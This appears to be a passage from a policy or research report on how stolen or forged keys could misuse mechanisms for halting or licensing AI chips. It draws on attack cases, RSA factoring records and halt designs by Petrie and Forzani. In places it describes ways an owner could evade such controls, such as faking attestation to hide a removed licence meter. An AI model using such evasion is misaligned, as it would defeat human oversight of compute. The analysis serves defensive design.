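The largest recent attempt to replace trusted keys involves the 2011 certificates that PCs use to check that Microsoft has approved their startup software. Microsoft issued successors in 2023, and the old certificates began to expire in June 2026. Almost every PC trusts the old ones, including machines that nobody maintains any more.

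Microsoft first has to add the new certificates to each computer's accepted list, which it can do through Windows updates. Replacing the KEK is harder because the change must be signed with the platform key, so Microsoft depends on the computer manufacturers. The computer then accepts both the old and new certificates, and the old ones remain as useful to an attacker as before until someone adds them to the forbidden list. After that, old recovery drives and installation discs will no longer start the computer. Microsoft left it to administrators to update the forbidden list by hand.

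BlackX, a bootkit (malware that loads before the operating system), exploited that gap. It attacked diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan in early 2026, and Kaspersky suspects APT41, a group linked to the Chinese state. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) reports that it uses the same flaw as the earlier BlackLotus bootkit. Microsoft fixed that flaw in 2022, but the old, vulnerable startup files still carry genuine Microsoft signatures. An attacker with administrator rights can therefore copy an old file onto a fully updated computer and start the computer with it to exploit the flaw. BlackX then installs the attackers' own key so that the computer will run their files.

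The certificate behind the old files expired on 19 October 2026. This makes no difference to the attack, according to the Kaspersky researchers quoted in The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026), because a computer still loads the files unless its forbidden list contains the certificate. The researchers think the attackers bet that few organisations had realised they needed the manual step. That guess is based on a handful of victims and doesn't measure how many machines still lack the repair. But four years after the 2022 repair, a well-resourced group evidently thought enough machines lacked it to justify building a new tool.

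An organisation that installs every revocation it receives can still be missing some that have been published. In July 2024 Microsoft published a batch of revocations to block a way around Secure Boot, but they did not reach the list kept by the UEFI Forum, the industry body that other systems get their updates from. Matrosov and Pagani found that those systems went without the revocations for about six months.

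BlackX needed only an old file with a valid signature, not a stolen key. The equivalent for AI chips would be vendor firmware that predates the licence meter. Anyone able to install that firmware could remove the meter, and replacing the regulator's key would not help. The chips would have to reject the older version, as the H100's rollback protection is designed to do. But the vendor would have to advance the rollback counter on every chip, including those whose owners would rather keep the old firmware.

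### Why the incidents do not add up to a rate

Companies and researchers reported at least five exposures of vendor keys in 2026: two at OpenAI and one each at GitHub, Keystone and HashiCorp. This count doesn't give a yearly risk for a halt key, because nobody knows how many comparable keys there were to steal. If there were 1,000, all equally exposed, the risk for each would be 0.5 percent a year, or about one in 20 over ten years. If there were 100,000, it would be about one in 2,000 over ten years. Nothing in the public record rules out either number of keys.

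The count of five is also unreliable. Some thefts never come to light, and Microsoft's might have stayed hidden if a customer had not alerted the company. Others are disclosed late or only in part. Kaspersky published its report on the Russian developer 17 months after the developer called for help and did not name the developer, whose customers may still not know they were at risk.

Whether a company discloses an exposed key also depends on what the fix requires. OpenAI had to tell its Mac users about the certificate because their apps would otherwise have stopped working, and GitHub needed its customers to install a new key. A company that can replace a key without anyone noticing has less reason to disclose the exposure, and a firmware vendor that cannot replace its key at all may prefer not to.

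The count is also inflated because it includes precautions against thefts that may not have happened. GitHub never said that the attacker had its key, and OpenAI thought the April theft had probably failed, but both companies sensibly acted as though their keys had been stolen. The growing number of such announcements may partly reflect companies becoming more careful.

The keys on the list were also more exposed than some halt keys would need to be. An automated build job uses a signing certificate many times a week and downloads outside code as it runs. A key that signs halt commands might go unused for years and could stay offline. But a key that signs usage licences for every chip every few weeks would need a system that is always running, so its risks would be much closer to those of OpenAI's and HashiCorp's keys.

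## Recorded cases of machines disabled through their own management controls

In the mass shutdowns on record, someone sent commands through controls that owners and vendors routinely use, for example to configure a modem, erase a lost laptop or immobilise a car whose buyer has stopped paying. Attackers did this to the satellite company Viasat in 2022 and apparently to the medical company Stryker in 2026, and a former employee did it to a Texas car dealership's customers in 2010. Nobody is known to have switched machines off with the keys stolen from Nvidia, MSI or Microsoft.

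In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped millions of computers without any attacker being involved. In October 2026, attackers spoiled food in French supermarkets through controllers so weakly protected that they did not need to steal anyone's credentials.

### Viasat's satellite modems, 2022

The American company Viasat sells broadband in Europe through the KA-SAT satellite. Early on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of Viasat customers' modems dropped off the network.

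Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that an intruder got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect from outside, and reached the part of the network used to manage the modems. The intruder then sent management commands to a large number of modems at once. Viasat calls these commands legitimate, because the modems were built to obey them. The commands overwrote data in the modems' flash memory that the modems needed to rejoin the network.

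At about 03:02 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the KA-SAT network with traffic that pushed other users offline. Staff were still trying to disconnect those modems when the number of other modems online began to fall. From about 04:15, large numbers across Europe went offline within roughly 45 minutes, including most of the active modems in Ukraine. KA-SAT served more than 100,000 customers, according to The Record.

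The damage was limited to one section of the network, which a subsidiary of the satellite's previous operator was still running for Viasat. Government customers that Viasat served directly through the same satellite kept their connections.

Viasat had largely stabilised the network within hours, but getting the modems working again took far longer. A factory reset could restore them all, and some recovered through over-the-air updates. Viasat replaced the rest because it judged that posting new modems was quicker than repairing the old ones. By 30 March, nearly five weeks after the attack, it had shipped almost 30,000 replacements to distributors and was ready to send more.

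The KA-SAT disruption also affected wind power in Germany, where The Record reports that 5,800 turbines malfunctioned. The turbines could still generate power, but their operators lost the satellite link they used to monitor and control them remotely.

Viasat found no sign that the attacker had tampered with its firmware or used its normal update process. But the day after Viasat published its account, the security firm SentinelOne described AcidRain, a program that erases modems and routers, and Viasat accepted that the modems had run it. The management command could therefore start a program of the attacker's choosing. A thief could do less with a halt command that can only stop a chip.

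*Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database kept by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, notes that several governments blamed Russia for the attack and that Russia denies carrying out such operations. American and EU officials believed the attack was meant to disrupt communication within the Ukrainian government and military.

### Stryker's laptops and phones, 2026

Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, lost the use of a large part of its computers on 11 March 2026. Employees around the world could not work, and the company sent them home and told them not to connect to its systems, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026).

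Stryker disclosed an attack on its internal Microsoft systems that remotely erased many employees' devices, and it found no evidence of malware, according to ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* (2026). An unnamed source told BleepingComputer that the attackers used Microsoft Intune, a service companies use to configure, lock and erase their staff's devices. The source said the attackers took over an administrator's account, created a new account with the highest level of access, then erased nearly 80,000 devices between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC. Stryker has not confirmed this sequence, so SOCRadar, a security company, treats it as a reasonable inference.

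According to Security Risk Advisors' *Stryker Corporation Cyberattack* (2026), the resets on the day of the attack also hit employees' own phones if they had enrolled them in Intune for work, and many people lost photos and mobile subscription details. This supports the view that the resets came through Intune, since enrolment is the most obvious thing that a private phone and an office workstation would have in common. The case is therefore strong enough to use, although the exact route into the administrator's account is uncertain.

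The size of the attack is less certain. *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) reports that Handala, the group that claimed responsibility, said it had erased more than 200,000 systems and copied about 50 TB of data. Critical Start's *Handala's Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026) repeats the 200,000 figure as fact. But that figure comes from the attackers, who had reason to exaggerate, and Stryker's investigators found no indication that anyone had copied data. The figure of 80,000 is more believable, though it rests on one anonymous source.

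Handala presents itself as an activist group, but Security Risk Advisors and Critical Start both link it to the Iranian state. The group said it was retaliating for American missile strikes, and it did not ask for a ransom.

Stryker said its medical devices were unaffected. Its electronic ordering system was still unavailable when ThaiCERT published its summary on 19 March, so customers had to order through sales representatives. Stryker would have had to set up each erased device again, and any data stored only on those devices was lost.

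Companies use the erase command to protect their data when someone loses a phone. At Stryker the command worked as designed, but attackers issued it. Requiring a second administrator to approve any mass erasure would have helped only if the first could not appoint the second. If the source is right, the attackers could create new administrators. A quorum signature for a halt key could have the same weakness if one organisation controlled the list of approved signers.

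### The Texas cars, 2010

Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, sold cars to people with poor credit. It fitted each car with a small box that could prevent the engine from starting or sound the horn. Staff controlled the boxes through a website and used them when a buyer fell behind on payments. The system could not stop a car that was already running.

In late February 2010, customers began complaining that their cars would not start or that their horns were going off at night. The dealership at first blamed mechanical faults. Wired magazine reported that March that more than 100 of the roughly 1,100 cars with the box were affected over about five days. The complaints ended when the dealership changed every employee's password.

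Police traced the commands to the home internet connection of a 20-year-old man whom the dealership had recently laid off. The dealership had closed his account, but he allegedly logged in with a colleague's. Some customers missed work or paid for a tow truck, and some could silence their horns only by disconnecting the battery.

The man needed no technical skill, and the website could not distinguish him from the colleague. Changing the passwords worked immediately because one operator ran the system that checked them, as with Microsoft's mail service.

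Nobody suspected sabotage for days, because cars often fail to start for innocent reasons. AI chips in large clusters also fail often, so someone who stopped them a few at a time might go unnoticed for a while.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel of its customers' computers, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends the software small files that describe new kinds of attack. Just after 04:00 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent one that made the software try to read a 21st input when it had only 20. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

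CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had received it by then, less than one percent of all Windows computers. The effects were much larger than that percentage suggests because the customers included airlines, hospitals and banks.

Crashed computers often did not stay running long enough to download the correction. In many cases staff had to start each one in recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the fault.

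Checking who sent the file would have made no difference, because it did come from CrowdStrike. The company's testing tool had a bug and approved it. A halt authority could make a similar mistake without any theft, for instance by issuing a batch of usage licences with serial numbers that the chips had already passed. Petrie's chips would reject those licences and stop when their current allowance ran out.

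CrowdStrike responded by promising to release such files in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first. Staged release would work well for usage licences, because an authority could renew some chips' permissions a few days before the rest. In an emergency, though, the authority would want to halt every chip at once, so staging would be a poor fit.

### Refrigeration in French supermarkets, 2026

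Cooling failed in supermarkets across France on the night of 11 October 2026, after attackers changed the defrost settings of the refrigeration controllers to high temperatures. *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), by the French government's computer emergency team, CERT-FR, puts the number of affected sites at about 700. Shops lost large amounts of food, and at least 15 fires broke out.

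Store directors thought the losses from a cyber-attack on refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets might reach tens of millions of euros, according to *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an investigation by the French security company Sekoia. A technician near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, and one freezer's target temperature went from −22°C to 150°C, according to press reports cited in Poireault's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (2026). The speed of the changes suggests a program was making them.

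Many of the controllers were made by the Danish company Danfoss and could be reached from the public internet. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) reports that security researchers had already found more than 2,700 such devices. They had also shown that an attacker could switch off the cooling while the controller went on reporting normal temperatures to staff. If someone could falsify an AI chip's status reports in the same way, the authority might believe that the chip had halted when it was still running.

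One known flaw was that the controller accepted a daily access code in place of a password. The code depended only on the date, so anyone who knew the formula could open any unit (Logan, 2026, *The Pain in the Cold Chain*). Danfoss had issued corrected firmware in 2025, but not all operators had installed it, and some older units no longer receive updates. Eight days after the attack, Logan stressed that nobody had confirmed that it was connected with these flaws. Sekoia later investigated with decoy devices and concluded that attackers had exploited unpatched Danfoss controllers. Its investigation did not cover the Dixell controllers that other affected shops used.

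In *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), CERT-FR told operators of controllers that may have been compromised to restrict network access, restore the factory settings, install all updates, change the secrets and reconfigure the device. Retailers called in refrigeration specialists, and many shops were still short of food on 14 October.

Despite the warning, attackers targeted refrigeration again on the night of 1 November, this time in about a dozen European countries. At three sites of the French blood service, they reset the cold rooms to 110°C before staff intervened. ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026) reports that this second wave hit more than 100 establishments.

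France blames the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. CERT-FR's evidence includes traces of Farsi on the attackers' servers and early coverage by a propaganda outlet linked to the unit, both of which an impostor could arrange. The same servers had also been used to survey other industrial equipment with methods known from the unit's earlier operations, which is stronger evidence. Paris prosecutors have issued arrest warrants for three Iranians. Iran's foreign ministry called the accusations "baseless and biased".

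### The five cases compared

| Case | Access used | Key or login | Machines affected | Time to effect | Time to recovery | Hands-on repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, 2022 | Network that manages the modems | Neither reported; misconfigured remote access | Tens of thousands of modems | About 45 minutes for most | Over a month for some customers | Often a replacement modem |
| Stryker, 2026 | Device-management service (reported) | Administrator's login (reported) | Nearly 80,000 devices (reported) | 3 hours | More than a week for ordering | New set-up of each device |
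| Texas cars, 2010 | Dealership's immobiliser website | Colleague's login | Over 100 cars | Spread over 5 days | Ended with the password change | Sometimes a tow or a disconnected battery |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The company's own update channel | Neither; a genuine sender's mistake | About 8.5 million computers | At most 78 minutes to send | About 10 days for 99 percent | For many machines |
| French refrigeration, 2026 | Controllers open to the internet | Neither needed | About 700 sites | One night | Several days for many shops | Reset and new configuration |

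### What would carry over to AI data centres

If the attributions are right, governments have disabled rivals' machines, whereas the Microsoft case left open whether a government with that ability would use it. Viasat, Stryker and the French supermarkets were all civilian companies, attacked during wars or periods of open hostility. None of the attackers seems to have been seeking a commercial or technological lead, so these cases are better evidence of the danger in a military crisis than of the risk of sabotage between competing AI developers.

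The cases also suggest that a thief would go after the people and systems allowed to issue commands before trying to extract a key. A hardware security module would not have helped Stryker or the Texas dealership. In a halt scheme, the equivalent target would be the office that decides which chips to stop, or the computer that sends its requests to the signing module.

Data centre administrators can already shut servers down remotely through their management controllers, so an intruder with the right login can stop a company's chips today. But that login normally works only on one company's or cloud provider's machines. In the Stryker and Texas cases, the harm was likewise confined to one organisation's systems. A halt key that every chip from one vendor accepted would reach all of that vendor's customers, much as CrowdStrike's update did. Separate keys for each customer, which also came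 up in the Boot Guard and Microsoft cases, would keep the damage from a theft closer to the scale of the Stryker case.

An attack using halt commands would also be fast, as these attacks were. Most of the Viasat modems that dropped offline did so within 45 minutes, and Stryker's devices were disabled within three hours. Microsoft took one day to block its stolen key after identifying the problem. Even that would be far too slow to stop a halt command that chips obey immediately, so revoking a key could prevent only a second attack. Usage licences would give more time, since a thief who interfered with renewals would have to wait for the current allowances to run out.

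A monitoring rule can help make remote control possible, as it did in the French case. European food law requires shops to keep timestamped temperature records, which Poireault says is one reason their refrigerators are online. Engineers could also use that connection to change the settings. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would likewise require some chips to answer a server. The risk of a halt would be small if the channel could only return an answer, and considerably greater if vendors also used it to change how the chip runs.

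Recovery should be easier in a data centre, where servers, technicians and spare parts are in one building, than it was for Viasat, which had to reach customers in homes across Europe. But CrowdStrike's customers also had technicians, and their recovery still took days because each machine needed attention. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, has 12,500 servers. If each took 15 minutes to repair by hand, 50 technicians would need about eight full shifts. A halt that left the firmware intact and let chips accept a signed order to resume would avoid most of this work.

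A halt key would differ most from these precedents in the need for that signed order. Stryker, the shops and CrowdStrike's customers could restore their machines themselves or with a supplier's help, without anyone else's permission. The owner of a halted AI chip might have to wait for the authority to sign a new permission, which it might hesitate to do until it understood the theft. If the chips still accepted the stolen key, the thief could stop them again as soon as they restarted.

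## Tests of whether signing power can be gained without taking the stored key

A private key can in principle be calculated from the matching public key, and a signature scheme is secure only while this takes too long to be practical. In 2024 a researcher calculated a private key this way for a working remote-control system, and in 2026 AI agents reduced the work needed for several other such calculations. Other researchers have used home-made electronics to read keys out of processors designed to keep them secret. None of these attacks involved breaking into the place where the owner stored the key.

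### GivEnergy's home batteries

GivEnergy, a British company, sold home batteries that customers could monitor and control over the internet. Its online service, like Microsoft's mail service, gave anyone who presented a validly signed token the same access as the account named in it. In July 2024 Ryan Castellucci, a security researcher who had just had a GivEnergy battery installed, noticed that the signature on a token was only 64 bytes long. An RSA signature is as long as the key that made it, so the key was only 512 bits long.

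Researchers first publicly factored a 512-bit RSA number (split it into its two primes) in 1999, and by 2015 a team could do it in four hours for $75 of rented computing. In *vpp hack*, a post on the personal website rya.nc, Castellucci describes factoring GivEnergy's 512-bit key in about a day. GivEnergy had not published its public key, but Castellucci worked it out from signed tokens. Castellucci then ran free factoring software overnight on a workstation and finished the job on a few hundred rented processor cores for $70.

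With the private key, Castellucci could sign a token for any account. Castellucci first tested the company's demonstration account, which avoided exposing a stranger's details. Account number 1 belonged to an administrator and gave access to other customers' systems. Castellucci put the number of batteries at tens of thousands, and a press report reposted by the forum user catloaf estimated 60,000 installations. Castellucci did not change the settings on anyone else's battery, so the test showed access to the controls but not a shutdown. GivEnergy agreed that an attacker could have reconfigured inverters, the devices that convert a battery's current for household use, but found no sign of this in its logs.

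Castellucci reported the problem late on 8 July. By the following evening GivEnergy had switched to a 4,096-bit key, and forged tokens no longer worked. The company says it fixed the flaw within six hours of the report, presumably counting from when its staff read the message. The repair was quick because GivEnergy's own servers checked the tokens. Problems in the batteries themselves lasted longer. According to Pen Test Partners' *GivEnergy enters administration legacy home batteries still expose customer networks*, some early batteries had the Wi-Fi password 12345678, and the company later became insolvent. A chip whose licences depend on one vendor's key could also outlive its vendor.

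A hardware security module would not have helped GivEnergy, since Castellucci did not need access to the stored key. The company would also have had no break-in to detect, and the first visible sign of such an attack is a valid signature that the owner did not make.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

In 1991 RSA Security published a list of numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered prizes for factoring them. Researchers still use the list to measure how strong RSA keys are. In 2020 researchers factored the 829-bit number, setting a record that stood for six years. The computation took about 2,700 core-years (equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years) and used tens of thousands of machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

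Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to factor an 896-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in both cases AI coding agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs that would otherwise have been idle. The second computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

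Later accounts of Lu's result credit Cognition's AI agent Devin. They are more convincing than Scientific American's early article, *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, which said that Lu had apparently used no AI. Lu had not answered the magazine's questions, and the article relied partly on a remark about "good old paper and pencil" that the magazine thought might be a joke. The article also quotes Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, as expecting the 862-bit number to take about three times as much computing as the 829-bit one. The agents therefore seem to have made a known method much easier to run on available hardware, without a new mathematical idea.

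The fastest publicly known method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve. By the standard estimate, the work it needs to factor a number N is proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln N)<sup>2/3</sup>)

By this estimate, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit key about 35 billion times as much. The last two rows of the table apply these ratios to Weis's 30 GPU-years. The ratios are rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms and assumes the software runs equally well on larger numbers.

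| RSA key length | Computing needed | Publicly factored? |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | About a day and $70 (2024) | Yes, first in 1999 |
| 829 bits | 2,700 core-years | Yes, in 2020 |
| 896 bits | 30 GPU-years | Yes, in September 2026 |
| 1,024 bits | About 900 GPU-years (estimate) | No |
| 2,048 bits | About a trillion GPU-years (estimate) | No |

If the work divided perfectly, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need a little over three days to break a 1,024-bit key and about ten million years to break a 2,048-bit one. Weis has said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets, which fits the first figure.

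Two other results from 2026 further reduce the computing power needed to attack old keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and forge signatures made with them using less computing power. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure against both methods. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, describes an attack on RSA without the padding that most systems add to a digest before signing it. The worked example with 33 and 7 also has no padding. Ferreira says that states could carry out the attack but that it is not very practical yet.

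### Choosing a key that has to last as long as the chip

Unlike GivEnergy, which could change its key in a day, a chipmaker cannot change a key fixed in silicon, so it has to choose one that will still be safe when the last chip goes out of use. A 1,024-bit key would already be a poor choice. A 2,048-bit key is the minimum in current practice, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. It has a very large margin against the published methods, and the September records barely reduced that margin.

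The larger risk is that somebody finds a better method. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, the model Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a way to halve the strength of HAWK's keys. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* reported that recovering a full private key from a small test version of HAWK took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

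Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. A scheme that aimed for 128 bits, a common target, would be left with 64. For comparison, *New RSA number factored* puts the 862-bit RSA key at about 74 bits.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which was easy because nobody had deployed it. If a chipmaker had already built HAWK's signature check into permanent memory, its customers would have been unable to replace the weakened scheme, just as MSI's customers cannot replace a leaked key fused into their hardware.

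It is less clear than it was a few months ago whether older schemes have similar weaknesses. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and that they are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. RSA and elliptic-curve signatures are the main kinds that the new standards replace, so it is reasonable to suspect, though only from the remedy, that at least one of them is affected. No public result breaks a properly made 2,048-bit RSA key, but the statement makes it unwise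 to treat such a key as safe for another ten years.

In response to the companies' findings, the National Security Agency told owners and suppliers of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). It also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). An AI chip with an RSA key in fixed memory could be an example.

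The security of the new standards is also somewhat uncertain. In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems related to those underlying ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm does not break lattice cryptography. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers found that the new attack needs vastly more computing against the current standards than older attacks, which were already impractical. But the group expects the new attack to improve. It recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that one scheme can quickly replace another.

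A halt design could follow most of this advice. The chip could store two public keys of different types and obey only orders that carry both signatures, so an attacker would have to break both schemes. Quick replacement is harder because the first check at start-up has to be in permanent memory. Storing only a fingerprint of the halt key would also help if the authority kept the public key secret until its first order, since outsiders would have nothing to calculate the private key from before then. This would suit an emergency command that might never be sent, but not licences that chips check every few weeks.

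### Keys inside the customer's own processor

Halt schemes may also depend on secrets inside the chips. A processor with confidential computing encrypts a program's memory to hide it even from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that genuine hardware is running particular software with this protection. The key that signs the attestation stays in the processor, or in software that the processor protects. A regulator could use attestations to check remotely that a chip still has its licence meter.

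In October 2025, Chuang, Seto, Berrios and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called *TEE.fail*. Using less than $1,000 in parts, they built a device that sits between a server's memory module and its motherboard and records the traffic between them. The server's encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so the researchers could watch for repeats to infer what the processor was computing and recover its secrets. They extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel system and also broke protections on AMD's processors.

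The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. That rules out most outside hackers but not the machine's owner, whom a licence meter is supposed to constrain. Intel and AMD do not promise that their technology will prevent such physical attacks. *WireTap*, published that autumn by some of the same researchers, describes a similar attack on an older type of memory. *Battering RAM*, by a separate European group, describes an attack on that older memory using a device that cost about $50.

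*TEE.fail* reports that its attack also undermines Nvidia's confidential computing, in which the GPU works with a protected environment on the host's Intel or AMD processor. Using that processor's attestation key, the attack could make an unprotected system look protected and run AI workloads on it without the safeguards. It did not extract a key from the GPU itself, which would probably be harder because an H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU die. The finding therefore weakens any scheme that relies on the whole server's report, but it is not evidence that Nvidia's own device keys are exposed.

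None of these attacks would let someone stop another company's chips, because a chip that checks signed halt commands holds only the authority's public key. The owner of an attacked chip could, however, fake its reports, for instance by claiming that a meter was still running after removing it. That would help an owner who was blocking a halt or smuggling chips.

If many chips share one secret, as Keystone's wallets apparently did, and use it to check halt commands, someone who disassembles one chip could gain the power to halt the rest.

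### How far to rely on "the key never leaves its hardware"

The authority's key would be much better protected than a customer's attestation key. It could be kept in a hardware security module in a guarded building, which an attacker would have to enter and then work on the device unnoticed. Such modules are not perfect. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab recovered a private key from a YubiKey, a small login device with a certified security chip, by measuring its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes. But Roche had to have the device and open it, and a regulator's module should be harder to reach.

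A key can also be weak from the moment the hardware creates it. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) showed that security chips made by Infineon had generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern. Anyone with the public key could test for the pattern, and the researchers estimated that calculating a 2,048-bit private key would take at most about 140 core-years, even though the private key had never left the chip. Estonia had to update the certificates on hundreds of thousands of identity cards. An authority could reduce this risk by having outside experts examine how its module creates keys.

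Storing a key in hardware designed never to release it therefore gives considerable protection against copying, which is how MSI and Clevo lost their keys. It gives no protection against someone who calculates the key or tricks authorised staff into signing. It is safer to assume that a well-funded customer can extract secrets from chips it owns.

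## What halt designs say about a stolen key

The published designs for halting AI chips focus far more on owners who want to keep their chips running than on outsiders who want to stop them. For example, in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want chips that can resist even state-level attackers, mainly because some owners will try to evade the controls. Three designs are detailed enough to show what a thief would gain: two licensing schemes by James Petrie and one in a Princeton thesis from April 2026.

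### Licences checked by firmware

Petrie's 2024 design keeps only the regulator's public key on the chip, so nothing stored there would help anyone forge a licence. Petrie considers theft of the regulator's private key, which would let chip owners write their own licences, and theft of the vendor's firmware-signing key. He adds that an attacker might not need to steal the vendor's key, because an employee of the chipmaker could create altered firmware or add a backdoor.

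Petrie describes both thefts as ways to keep chips running without permission. The design could also fail by halting chips that are allowed to run. Petrie suggests that chipmakers deliver the regulator's licences from their existing servers, which would spare the regulator from running its own delivery system. An intruder on those servers could not forge licences but could withhold them, so owners would need another way to get them. He mentions applying by email or through a web portal for chips without an internet connection, and the same route could serve as a backup for everyone.

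### Thousands of off-switches on each chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes moving the check from the firmware into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and allow it only with a current licence. To defeat the system, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use roughly half a percent of an H100's transistors.

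To renew its allowance, a block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to the authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the block generates a new number for each renewal.

Petrie builds the public key into the circuit so that nobody can replace it. He prefers this to writing the key into fuses after manufacture, when someone could set it wrongly by accident or on purpose. The chip contains no secrets, so an owner would gain nothing from the extraction attacks used on Intel and AMD processors.

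Petrie chose a dead-man's switch because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that may be in unknown places, shielded and offline. A thief therefore has no halt command to forge. But Petrie also considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the licence-signing key, which would make the chips permanently useless. To prevent this, he proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, with hardware security modules and strict physical access controls. Each backup makes it harder to destroy every copy but gives a thief another one to steal.

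The signing system would also have to produce 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, on Petrie's assumptions of a million chips, a thousand blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. A key used that often cannot be kept in a safe, and no person could review each request.

Petrie also recommends mixing several kinds of block on one chip, so that a weakness in one kind does not unlock the whole chip. Some kinds would use secrets shared with the authority instead of public keys, so the authority would need a copy of every block's secret. At 32 bytes each, the secrets for a billion blocks would fit on a 32 GB memory stick. A thief who copied them could not run a chip that also contained other kinds of block. It would be worse if the authority lost the secrets, because a chip needs all its kinds of block to work, and the authority could no longer license any chip with this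 kind. Mixing kinds of block therefore protects against forged licences but adds ways to cause an unauthorised halt.

### A trigger checked against a secret on the chip

In Forzani's (2026) *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, by contrast, the chip works until it receives an order to stop. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message, and a circuit on the chip disables or slows the computation if the message is genuine. The circuit reads data on its way to memory, and neither the operating system nor the AI model can detect this. Forzani wrote the circuit in a hardware description language for two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepted genuine messages and rejected old ones. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or around a microsecond at 1.5 billion cycles a second, and a forged order would take effect just as fast.

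The method, ChaCha20-Poly1305, uses the same secret to create a message and to check it, so every chip would contain the secret needed to forge an order to it. If each chip had its own secret, an owner who extracted one could not use it to halt other people's chips, but the monitor would need a list of all the secrets, and that list would be worth stealing. The trigger is also a toggle, so a thief could use it to restart chips that the monitor had stopped.

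Forzani also experimented with hiding the trigger in ordinary sentences. The model itself would have to process these sentences to decode the trigger, and statistical analysis could detect them. If such a channel accepted text from the public, someone with the secret could send a halt order without breaking into the data centre.

A public-key signature would avoid storing the secret on the chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, expect the cryptographic check to account for most of the delay in triggering a halt, but describe that delay as minimal compared with the time AI workloads take. A slower public-key check would therefore add little delay relative to the workload.

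### Which attack causes which harm

The table shows what an attacker could do under the three designs. The first row covers halt commands, the next three cover usage licences, and the last could apply to any chip that runs signed firmware.

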